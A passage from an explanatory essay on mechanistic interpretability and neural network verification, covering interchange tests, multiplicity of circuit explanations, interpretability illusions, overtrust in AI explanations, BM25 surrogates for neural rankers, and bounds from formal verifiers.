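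A rival algorithm compares the first symbol with the third and the second with the fourth. Both algorithms output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so the rival is right on all 16 inputs and no test of outputs could separate them. But the rival fails the test when the base is 0,0,0,0 and the source is 1,1,0,0. In the source, the first and third symbols differ, and inserting that fact into the rival's run on the base changes its answer to "no". In the network, all four neurons are zero on both inputs, so copying any of them leaves the answer at "yes".

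Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Suppose one neuron held *p* + *q* and another held *p* − *q*, where *p* is the variable we want to swap. Neither neuron holds *p*, but half their sum does. Investigators therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-expresses the layer's values in new coordinates. They swap one coordinate and convert back:

$$h_{\text{new}}=\varphi^{-1}\big(\text{chosen coordinates of }\varphi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{the rest of }\varphi(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

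Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on a version of the matching task passed the test only after a rotation of its coordinates. The usual way to find such a map is distributed alignment search, which trains the map until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts. Because the map is trained to produce those answers, the resulting match can come more from the map than from the network.

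### Many explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates produce XOR, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

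"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read consistently as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The paper also reports a search that started with two candidate formulas and looked for them in the network. Both formulas passed the interchange test perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match them to the network.

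The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Every network's circuits could be read in more than one way. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

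These counts probably exaggerate the difficulty. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as a different explanation if it appears in different neurons, and they count a circuit as different if it has one extra, unnecessary connection. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so the tests have few distinct cases to check. When they trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

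Having several explanations also matters less for a proof about a fixed domain than for predictions outside the tested inputs. If two algorithms both equal the network on every input in the domain, a proof can use whichever is simpler. Physicists similarly choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues give as an example of rival accounts with identical predictions. But algorithms that agree on the tested inputs can give different predictions outside them. The two matching algorithms agree on every string of 0s and 1s, but on 0,1,0,2 the original outputs "yes", because neither pair matches, and the rival outputs "no".

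The problem also occurs in pretrained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that an investigator would report as an explanation. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two standard kinds of ablation, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

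*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives backup components as one reason for such disagreements. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, corrupting one has no effect because the other takes over, so an experiment that breaks components one at a time misses both. Restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so an experiment that repairs components one at a time finds both. If the answer needs both heads, the first experiment finds them and the second misses them.

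Noise is another reason a recognised algorithm can give false confidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in the same model from different samples of inputs can overlap very little. In the fast approximate method that many investigators use, the noise often exceeds the signal. Better estimates might settle on one explanation, so this instability doesn't prove that several are correct.

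Researchers disagree about whether circuits that look different also function differently. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Bayat Makou and colleagues found that changing the statistics of the inputs produced different circuits that carried out the same computation. But when *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis, the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in function. A company's description of its model to a regulator could then depend on which reasonable choices its analysts made.

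### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes fairly mild conditions, mainly that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that the later layers can produce every possible answer from some internal state.

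If a layer has a different internal state for every input, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that state, look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and after a swap choose an internal state that leads to the predicted answer. The map is then running the algorithm, and the network only supplies states that identify the inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-written matching network because its neurons have the same values for 0,0,0,0 and 1,1,0,0, so the map can't identify which of the two inputs the network received.

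The experiments are more alarming than the theorem because they show that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A flexible map perfectly aligned a simple algorithm for this task with models whose weights were still random. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

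There are three good replies, and the same paper supplies evidence for each.

One possible safeguard is to restrict the map between the network and the algorithm to rotations. With this restriction, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively reassuring but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Some networks may also store information in ways that no rotation can extract.

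If the same search also succeeds on an untrained network, the match comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. This control takes little compute, and it would have shown at once that the perfect scores on the name task were not evidence of a learned algorithm.

A map should be tested on new material. The alignment failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training. A map that had found the network's own variable should have worked on new names, as the network does.

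Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, but they deny that every such algorithm *explains* the network. In their view, a good explanation predicts what the network will do in cases nobody has examined, so a match between an algorithm and a network is worth having only if it holds on new inputs. Limits on the map are useful because they make this more likely.

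Restricting the map helps less than one might hope. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99 percent of two-digit additions right. If the model has a variable for the carry, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't produce this effect reliably, but adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates could, so the researchers would seem to have found a carry variable.

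But when they deleted those two coordinates, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting two random coordinates left it at about 99.1. This suggests that the model hardly needs the supposed carry to add, though the small drop isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for deleted parts. The deletion test still raised a doubt that the successful swap had not. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map had joined two unrelated directions, one that differs between sums with and without a carry and one that shifts the answer by ten. They could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

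### The dispute over patching one direction

An earlier dispute concerned a simpler version of the same problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

The output depends only on the third unit. The first unit carries *x* but has no effect on the output, and the second could change the output but is always zero.

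We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The starting values are (1, 0, 1). The patch adds 2 to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would have the same effect on the output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. Instead, it uses variation in the first unit, which the output doesn't depend on, to activate the second, which is otherwise inactive.

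Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Values above 100 percent mean that the model favoured the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Same patch without the part that later weights ignore |
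|---|---|---|
| One direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | – |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the MLP direction has a large effect, yet patching the entire layer slightly *strengthens* the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the network ignores also eliminates most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine location of the signal.

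Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Their best argument applies the test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. Part of that direction is also ignored by the output weights. When that part is removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the one direction that should pass the test fails it. There is no reason to expect a network to store information only in directions that later weights use.

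They also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They regularly see about 85 percent in their own work, so they consider 4.2 percent a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so a patch that removes half of the preference can matter even if it seldom changes the answer by itself.

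Wu and colleagues are right that the ignored part is not a reliable sign of a false match, but the comparison with the whole layer doesn't depend on it. If replacing everything in a layer has no effect and replacing one direction has a large one, the patch has probably put the network in a state that it doesn't reach by itself. The patch may still be fine for steering the network, but it is poor evidence for predicting what the network does without interference.

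### Scrubbing away what shouldn't matter

In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by changing everything that is unimportant according to it. Most patching experiments instead change something important. An investigator writes down which input features each component is supposed to depend on, then replaces the component's value with its value from a random input that shares those features. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

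In the toy ranker from the beginning, *a* = *n*, *b* = max(0, *n* − 20) and the score is 2*a* − 5*b*. According to the explanation, *b* doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it with its value from a random document. If no document has more than 20 occurrences of the word, nothing changes. If one has 100, its *b* value of 80 can replace the value for a document with 10 occurrences, and the score falls from 20 to −380. Scrubbing detects the unexplained remainder once the collection contains a document that activates it.

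Causal scrubbing usually reports an average, though. If only one document in a thousand repeats the word more than 20 times, 99.9 percent of the replacements change nothing, and a small drop in average performance could be mistaken for noise. The method can also miss errors that cancel each other out. Unlike a single patch, it tests the whole explanation at once, but only on inputs that someone has thought to include.

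### Accounts that fail on new inputs

The hand-written matching network passes all 256 interchange tests on 0s and 1s. Given 0,1,0,2, it computes |1 − 2| = 1 and outputs "no", whereas the algorithm outputs "yes" because neither pair matches. The network relied on mismatched symbols always differing by exactly one, which no test with only 0s and 1s could reveal.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the same weakness in trained networks. They trained small two-layer transformers to match brackets, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". The trained networks resembled a hand-written algorithm for transformers, in which the first layer computes each position's nesting depth and the second finds the most recent open bracket at the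 current depth.

To study the second layer, the researchers simplified it using methods common in interpretability research. One method kept only the few most important dimensions of the vectors that control attention. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right, so anyone relying on the simplification would have underestimated the original network.

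Another simplification made the opposite error. The researchers forced the second layer to attend to a single bracket, as the human algorithm does, instead of spreading its attention. This version closely matched the original network until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. At those depths, the original got about 75 percent right and the simplified version did slightly better. Matching brackets by depth works at any depth, so someone who reasoned from the algorithm would expect no errors. The algorithmic description therefore overstates the network's accuracy, which is the more dangerous mistake for a safety claim.

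Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The simplified models again matched the originals less closely on the unfamiliar languages. The gap was larger for predictions that depend on a precise rule, such as closing a bracket, than for predictions supported by many local clues. Recognised algorithms follow precise rules, so a close match on familiar data may be least reliable in the cases where people most want to use it.

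Later work has tried to measure this fragility or remove it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for certifying that a circuit stays the same when someone adds or removes a limited number of the examples used to find it. It also describes work by Hadad and colleagues that certifies that a fixed circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input. Neither guarantee covers a new kind of input, such as a third symbol or an eleventh level of brackets. Covering such inputs requires a bound on the unexplained remainder over the whole domain.

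### Readers who trust too much

Even a sound explanation can do harm if it makes people less careful. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. The models behaved alike but differed in how many features, such as the number of bathrooms, they used and in whether participants could see how those features produced the price.

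People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, since participants who were busy with the model's formula may have paid less attention to what was unusual about the apartment.

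Explanations in words can also give false confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reviews a study in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

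*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) gives figures that show how little some explanations help. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion with or without an explanation, and could then switch. These are the shares who switched when the AI had disagreed with them:

| Participants | Explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
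| No experience with AI | Text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | Text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experience with AI | Bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text persuaded inexperienced participants almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Experienced participants who saw bar charts switched to the AI's answer more often when it was wrong. Only experienced participants who read text showed much ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

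*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a user study of flawed reasoning, found that people who missed an error in a model's reasoning agreed with and trusted the model more than people who caught the error. On seven-point scales, those who missed it averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, while those who caught it averaged 3.30 and 1.99. The study can't show whether trust made people miss errors, because catching an error is also a good reason to trust a model less.

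Explanations can also improve people's judgement. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI, and explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. The paper also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations help when they show where and why the AI might fail.

None of these experiments tested engineers who had read that a ranker computes BM25. Most participants had only minutes to make a small decision, while a professional auditor can run further tests. But the name of a trusted formula is a very short explanation that leaves out where the ranker fails, which is the kind of information that seems to help. A more useful description would be "This ranker detects matching words but sometimes lowers a page's score for repeating them."

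### When partial understanding finds a failure

The case for looking inside networks is strongest where an incomplete explanation has helped people find errors that ordinary tests missed. In the name task, for example, GPT-2 Small prefers the right name in more than 99 percent of standard sentences. Wang and colleagues, who first worked out the circuit for this task, found that it detects the repeated name and suppresses it.

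If GPT-2 suppresses whichever name occurs twice, an extra sentence that mentions Mary again should confuse it, because both names then occur twice. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences, and GPT-2 chose the wrong name much more often. A person would find the extended text just as easy. Their explanation left out parts of the model, but it was specific enough for them to work out which unusual inputs to try.

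Geiger and colleagues describe a more general result by Huang and colleagues (2025). A model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Its success depends largely on whether it maps the new wording onto the procedure it already has. Huang and colleagues checked the internal variables of that procedure and could predict the model's success on variations where other prediction methods failed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites similar work by Sun, who found that models generalise better to longer and differently structured inputs when they use consistent circuitry across variants of a task.

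Classical formulas can also guide testing when the network doesn't follow them. For example, van Marken and Petcu found the failures in TAS-B by comparing its behaviour with BM25's prediction about repeated words, which did not hold.

### Checks on a claimed match

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest preferring explanations that succeed on new data and are hard to vary, meaning that one can't easily adjust them to fit a result they didn't predict. The experiments above test for these properties, and the BM25 account of MiniLM has passed some of these tests.

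| Check | What it guards against | The BM25 account of MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same analysis on random or untrained parts | A flexible method that finds the algorithm anywhere | Done for the regression, with random numbers; no untrained ranker |
| Delete the located parts, and as many random parts | A variable that can steer the network but plays no role in it | Deletion destroys the match signal; no random comparison |
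| Keep the fitted account fixed and apply it to new kinds of input | A match that holds only on familiar data | New coefficients for each new collection |
| Test the closest rival | A familiar name for a broader family of algorithms | Plain TF-IDF remains possible |
| Repeat the search with another method | A circuit that depends on the analyst's choices | Eight of another method's top ten heads agree |
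| Predict a failure, then look for it | An account that can explain any result afterwards | No reported test |

The last check is the hardest to pass by accident. The surrogate formula for MiniLM scores every document, so it also predicts which pairs the ranker will put in the wrong order. Someone could list a few hundred of these predicted mistakes for a collection that wasn't used to fit the formula, then run the ranker and count how many it makes.

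## Which guarantees survive when the match is only approximate?

Testing a surrogate on a few hundred pairs of documents shows how often it errs. A guarantee also requires a limit on the size of its errors for any document in the domain. With such a limit, some provable properties of BM25 also hold for a network that approximates it.

### Two properties of BM25

Let *K* stand for *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b*|*d*|/*L*), the part of the formula that depends on the document's length. A query word that occurs *n* times then contributes its IDF times (*k*₁ + 1)*n*/(*n* + *K*). If one more occurrence replaces a word that isn't in the query, the length stays the same and the fraction changes by

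$$\frac{(k_1+1)(n+1)}{n+1+K}-\frac{(k_1+1)n}{n+K}=\frac{(k_1+1)K}{(n+K)(n+1+K)}$$

The simpler proof at the start showed only that this change is positive, so one more query word never lowers the score unless that word's IDF is negative. The formula also gives the size of the gain.

The condition on length matters because adding a query word can lower a page's total credit by making the page longer. Suppose the average page has 50 words, and a 50-word page contains "Wellesley" once and "college" ten times. For the query "Wellesley college", adding an eleventh "college" raises the credit for "college" by 0.036. But the added length lowers the credit for "Wellesley" by 0.056, so the total falls by 0.02.

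The second property is that a word can never contribute more than *k*₁ + 1 times its IDF, because *n*/(*n* + *K*) is always below 1. On a page of average length, the first occurrence contributes exactly the IDF, so all further repetitions together add less than *k*₁ times the IDF. For "Wellesley", with an IDF of 6.91 and *k*₁ at 1.2, the repetitions add less than 8.29 points, however many there are. A search company worried about keyword stuffing would want the same guarantee for its neural ranker.

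### What carries over to the network

Write the network's score *s* as the surrogate's score plus the unexplained remainder:

$$s(d)=\hat{s}(d)+r(d),\qquad |r(d)|\le e\ \text{ for every document } d \text{ in the domain}$$

For two documents *A* and *B*, the worst case is that the remainder lowers *A* by *e* and raises *B* by *e*. Therefore

$$s(A)-s(B)\ \ge\ \hat{s}(A)-\hat{s}(B)-2e$$

If the surrogate puts *A* ahead by more than 2*e*, the network must also put *A* ahead.

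The "Wellesley college" example can be applied to an imaginary network whose surrogate is BM25 itself, on the same scale. In that example, the page with one occurrence of each word scored 9.10, and no page without "Wellesley" could score above 4.83. If *e* is 1, the network gives the first page at least 8.10 and any page in the domain without "Wellesley" at most 5.83, so the first page certainly ranks higher. If *e* is 2.5, the limits are 6.60 and 7.33, and the network might reverse the order.

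The limit on how many points repetition can add also holds, but it is looser. If *e* is 1, repeating "Wellesley" can add at most 8.29 + 2 = 10.29 points to the network's score.

The rule that one more query word never lowers the score does not survive, because each further repetition adds less to the BM25 score:

| Occurrences of "Wellesley" | Gain in BM25 score | Must the network's score rise if *e* is 1? |
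|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 6.91 | Yes |
| From 1 to 2 | 2.59 | Yes |
| From 2 to 3 | 1.36 | No |
| From 10 to 11 | 0.13 | No |

The gain from each extra occurrence shrinks roughly with the square of the count, so for any *e* above zero it eventually drops below 2*e*. After that, the only guarantee left is that an extra occurrence can't lower the score by more than 2*e*. Proving the full rule would require a different bound, on how much the remainder changes when one word changes.

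Bounding the change can also tighten guarantees about orderings. In the toy ranker from the beginning, the surrogate is 2*n* and the remainder is −5 times the number of occurrences beyond 20. If documents contain at most 22 occurrences, the remainder lies between −10 and 0, so *e* is 10 and the rule above requires a gap of more than 20 points, or at least eleven occurrences. But two remainders in that range can't differ by more than 10, so a gap of six occurrences is enough. Five would be too few, since documents with 17 and 22 occurrences both score 34. If documents can contain 100 occurrences, the remainder reaches −400 while the surrogate's scores span only 200 points, so this argument guarantees no ordering.

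A guarantee for MiniLM would require both a bound on the remainder and a proof that the surrogate satisfies BM25's rules, since the surrogate isn't BM25 itself. Lu and colleagues provide neither.

### Why a correlation can't supply the bound

The surrogate's scores correlate with MiniLM's at 0.82, which leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. To get a feeling for what that means, suppose the two sets of scores were jointly normal (each bell-shaped, with a linear relation between them). For two query-document pairs picked at random, the chance that the surrogate and the ranker order them differently is

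$$\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

where ρ is the correlation. At 0.82 this is 0.19, or about one pair in five. For BM25 itself, at 0.42, it is 0.36. Getting it down to one pair in a hundred would take a correlation of 0.9995.

In this model, a reversal is less likely when the surrogate's scores are further apart. The chance is 11 percent when they differ by one standard deviation of the ranker's scores, and 0.7 percent when they differ by two. It never reaches zero, because a normal distribution has no largest error and so no *e* exists. A real ranker's remainder does have a maximum on any finite set of documents, but it can't be calculated from the correlation. The one-in-five figure is also only a rough guide to errors within a results page, because most random pairs come from different queries, which a search engine never has to compare.

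Random sampling can provide a weaker guarantee. If 3,000 randomly chosen documents all have remainders below *e*, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand documents from the same source have remainders above it. That may be enough for ordinary pages, but the guarantee doesn't cover pages that spammers choose deliberately.

Good rankings can't supply *e* either, as an earlier attempt to imitate neural rankers with BM25 shows. *Explain like I am BM25* (Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues, 2023) kept BM25's formula and used a program to add and remove words from each query until BM25's top ten results resembled the neural ranker's as closely as possible. For "what is the most popular food in switzerland", the rewritten query for one ranker included "vacherin", a Swiss cheese.

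With rewritten queries, BM25 reached up to 96 percent of a neural ranker's nDCG, a measure of ranking quality (0.676 against 0.702). With the original queries, it scored 0.460. The ranked lists matched much less closely. On an overlap measure that equals 1 for identical lists, the best average for any ranker was about 0.52, and that ranker was not the one with the 96 percent figure. Two lists can be almost equally good and still contain different documents, so a surrogate can come close to a ranker's quality without predicting its results. The program also needed the ranker's results to rewrite the query, so the method can explain an existing ranking but cannot predict a new one.

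### People who look for the worst case

Average errors understate the risk when someone benefits from finding the exceptions. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how far changing a single word could move a document in a ranked list of 100. Their most effective method raised the document in up to 91 percent of cases on a BERT-based ranker, by about 13 places on average. On a second ranker, the best result was 65 percent and about 12 places. These results relied on access to the ranker's internals, and without it, success rates ranged from 31 to 57 percent.

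BM25 also raises a page's score when someone adds a query word, so a rise in rank isn't necessarily a departure from BM25. Karmakar and colleagues don't report how the same edits changed the pages' BM25 scores, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from the remainder. They do show that a small edit can have a large effect, and that pages ranked roughly 40 to 80 are the easiest to move.

Switching to another kind of ranker may not help much. According to *Led to Mislead* (2026), manipulated text that works on one neural ranker also works on others, including cross-encoders and rankers built on large language models. A useful *e* would have to hold for pages written to deceive the ranker.

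### How verifiers get a worst-case bound

Programs called neural network verifiers compute such bounds without knowing what algorithm a network uses. The simplest method pushes ranges of values through the network. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, use a small example with two inputs between 1 and 2:

$$f_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad f_2=\max(0,-2f_1),\quad f_3=\max(0,f_1),\quad y=f_2+2f_3$$

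The task is to prove that *y* is always greater than −1. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, *f*₁ lies between 0 and 1. Then *f*₂ must be 0, *f*₃ lies between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2, so a few lines of arithmetic prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

This method doesn't account for how values depend on each other, so its ranges can be too wide. In the example, *f*₃ always equals *f*₁, so their difference is zero, but subtracting their ranges gives −1 to 1. Over many layers, this excess width builds up until the final range is too wide to prove anything. Better verifiers therefore bound each neuron between two straight-line functions instead of two fixed numbers. If *z* lies between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, *z*) lies between 0 and (*z* + 1)/2. Because the upper limit still depends on *z*, some of the excess width cancels in later calculations.

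If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a neuron is on and one where it is off. In each case, the neuron's behaviour is exactly linear. Standard methods for linear problems can then finish the proof or find a counterexample, unless more neurons need splitting. With 50 undecided neurons, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, about a thousand trillion.

Cleverer splitting helps in practice, but the problem remains NP-complete, because a network can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem, a hard kind of logic puzzle. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is false, and 0 if it is true. A network that adds up one such neuron per clause outputs 0 only when every clause is true, so proving that it never outputs 0 means proving that the puzzle has no solution.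 The field's annual competition includes a benchmark of 100 networks built this way, with extra neurons to rule out values between 0 and 1.

### What size of network they can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe that competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

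The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, four times as many as MiniLM. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because a proof also gets harder as the set of inputs grows, and some of the problems for that classifier allow only one pixel to change. The best verifier settled 38 of 60 problems on a set of smaller image classifiers, chosen partly because it had failed on them before.

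Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The problems let each colour value change by at most 1/255. MiniLM has more than 400 times as many parameters as these models. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), lists the same sizes for the vision transformers, so these benchmarks didn't grow between the two years.

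Text poses a further problem, because verifiers work on continuous ranges of numbers and sentences are discrete. The competition's text benchmark therefore turns paraphrases of a sentence into vectors and draws the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must show that a classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the much larger language model that produced the vectors.

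The specifications have become more useful for the question about BM25. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a property called ε-equivalence, which requires the outputs of two networks to stay within ε of each other on the same input. If one of the networks is the surrogate, this is the bound *e*. The competition's old input format could describe only one network at a time, but the version introduced in 2026 allows several. Some benchmarks for networks that estimate the size of database results also test whether a larger input always gives a larger output, which is close to testing whether one more query word ever lowers a score. Both requirements can now be stated, but apparently no verifier can settle them for MiniLM on realistic documents.

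Verifiers can be wrong as well. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample. One tool had 955, mostly because of a late bug. One remedy is for the verifier to output its proof so that a simpler program can check it. These proofs can be enormous, but Isac and colleagues cut their size by 37 to 82 percent on average by deleting steps that aren't necessary for the conclusion.

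### Building the simpler network so that its proof counts

The BM25 surrogate came from a regression, which keeps the error small on average but doesn't limit it in the worst case. Abstraction-based verification covers the worst case because an engineer builds a smaller network whose range of possible outputs always contains the original network's output. Any property proved for the whole range therefore holds for the original too.

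*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) does this by merging neurons. Suppose that on the chosen domain one neuron's value stays between 1.0 and 1.2 and another's between 1.1 and 1.3, and that they feed the next neuron with weights 2 and −1. Together they contribute at least 2 × 1.0 − 1.3 = 0.7 and at most 2 × 1.2 − 1.1 = 1.3. The smaller network replaces both neurons with "some number between 0.7 and 1.3", a range that always contains their true contribution.

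Widening the ranges can produce false alarms, in which the smaller network seems to violate the requirement but the original doesn't. The program then makes the smaller network more precise, which also makes it larger, and tries again. A complete proof shows both that the smaller network meets the requirement and that its range contains the original's outputs. Elboher and colleagues present this as a framework and leave the evaluation for later, so we don't yet know how much work it saves.

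The method merges neurons whose values are similar, whatever they represent, so it doesn't need to recognise an algorithm. But a recognised algorithm could also serve as the abstraction. If someone could prove that a ranker's score always stays within *e* of BM25's, then BM25 "plus or minus *e*" would be an abstraction of the ranker in the same sense. It remains an open question whether a formula that people understand gives a tighter range than an equally small network produced by automatic merging.

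### Certifying one mechanism

A less ambitious goal is to prove something about one attention head. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that tests whether a finding about one input holds for all inputs in a small neighbourhood around it. For example, it can certify that a head gives the most attention to the same word throughout that neighbourhood.

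The method is more precise because it uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose that within the neighbourhood the weight on one word lies between 0.5 and 0.7, on a second between 0.3 and 0.5, and on a third between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can't be more than 0.3. The first word therefore always gets the most weight, whereas the ranges alone would allow the first two to tie at 0.5.

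Zhang and colleagues applied this to two heads in GPT-2 Small that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting repeated names in the task with Mary and John. They used 60 sentences and three sizes of neighbourhood:

| Share of sentences with the head's main target certified | Smallest neighbourhood | Twice as large | Four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.10 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Head 0.1 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

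Both heads had the same label in the published circuit, but one is far more stable than the other. A failed certificate doesn't prove that a head is unstable, because the bounds may be too loose. Loose bounds are probably a minor concern in GPT-2's first layer, where both heads are. In a separate comparison on that layer, the method certified 70.2 percent of cases, and a search for counterexamples showed that no method could have certified more than 72.7 percent.

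However, the neighbourhoods are very small. Zhang and colleagues perturbed the word vectors by only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certificate for a sentence covers no other sentence. In a much smaller model, they also tried a region spanned by five paraphrases of the same length, which does contain other real sentences. They certified 43 to 57 percent of cases for one head and 0 to 57 percent for the other, depending on the paraphrases.

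Beyond the first layer, the certificates are also not proofs. They rely on an approximation error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, because the error bound that Zhang and colleagues can prove is far larger. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is a strong test of the certificates. The bounds also get looser in bigger models. In the second layer of GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 percent of cases, compared with an upper limit of 91 percent from the search, and each input took about 45 minutes.

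For MiniLM, certificates of this kind could be a first step towards *e*. The match signal is the attention of its matching heads, which Lu and colleagues call soft term frequency, so a bound on that attention would limit how far the signal can differ from a real word count. To be useful to a search company, the bound would have to cover whole families of documents instead of a fraction of one word swap. The layers between the matching heads and the final score, including their MLPs, would also need bounds.

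## Does knowing the algorithm make the proof shorter?

Conventional verifiers work through a network's arithmetic without using any information about its purpose. If recognising an algorithm helps with verification, someone who knows the algorithm should be able to prove an equally strong guarantee with less computation. Gross and colleagues tested this on a task small enough to check every input, so they could measure exactly how much each shortcut weakened the guarantee.

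### The largest of four numbers

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average the copies were correct on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The computation splits into three paths. The attention path (QK, for "query" and "key") sets how much weight the head gives to each of the four numbers. The copying path (OV, for "output" and "value") sets how a number changes the scores of the 64 possible answers when the head attends to it. The direct path skips the head, so the last number in the sequence also affects the scores independently of attention.

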